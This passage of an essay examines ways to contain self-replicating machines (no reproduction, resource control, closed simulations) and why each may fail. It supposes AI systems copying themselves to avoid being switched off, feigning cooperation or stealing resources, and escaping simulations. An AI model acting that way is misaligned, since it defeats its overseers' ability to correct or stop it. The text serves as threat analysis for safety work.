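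Designers could instead build machines that don't reproduce, since a kitchen robot has no need to. That would prevent the explosive growth in Drexler's example. But a program can take over ever more disk space without copying itself, and a capable robot might decide to copy itself in case it is switched off. Selection could also continue through sales, as it did with web browsers. Leaving out reproduction is therefore enough only if the machine can't find its own way to copy itself or grow, and if people have better reasons for copying a design than its sales.

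People could also control the machines' energy and computing power. Masumori and Ikegami hope for something similar, a society in which cooperative machines get more resources, so that cooperation becomes the best way to survive. This assumes that machines can't get resources more easily by stealing them or pretending to cooperate.

Control over machines that can copy themselves has to be almost perfect. If one escaped and its descendants doubled every day, there would be about a billion after 30 days. Destroying 999 out of every 1,000 would set them back by only about ten days. Today's large models need so much computing power that such growth is much less likely, but a small program wouldn't face the same limit.

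Finally, designers could keep all copying and selection inside closed simulations. This assumes that the agents can't get out, which is much more plausible for a tiny network that controls a simulated animal than for a language model that writes and runs code. It also assumes that selection stops when training does, but Dodgson and colleagues describe their system as having no boundary between training and deployment, with the same resource limit governing its behaviour throughout. Even if selection does stop, the robots will keep any drives they evolved when they leave the simulation to work in real homes.
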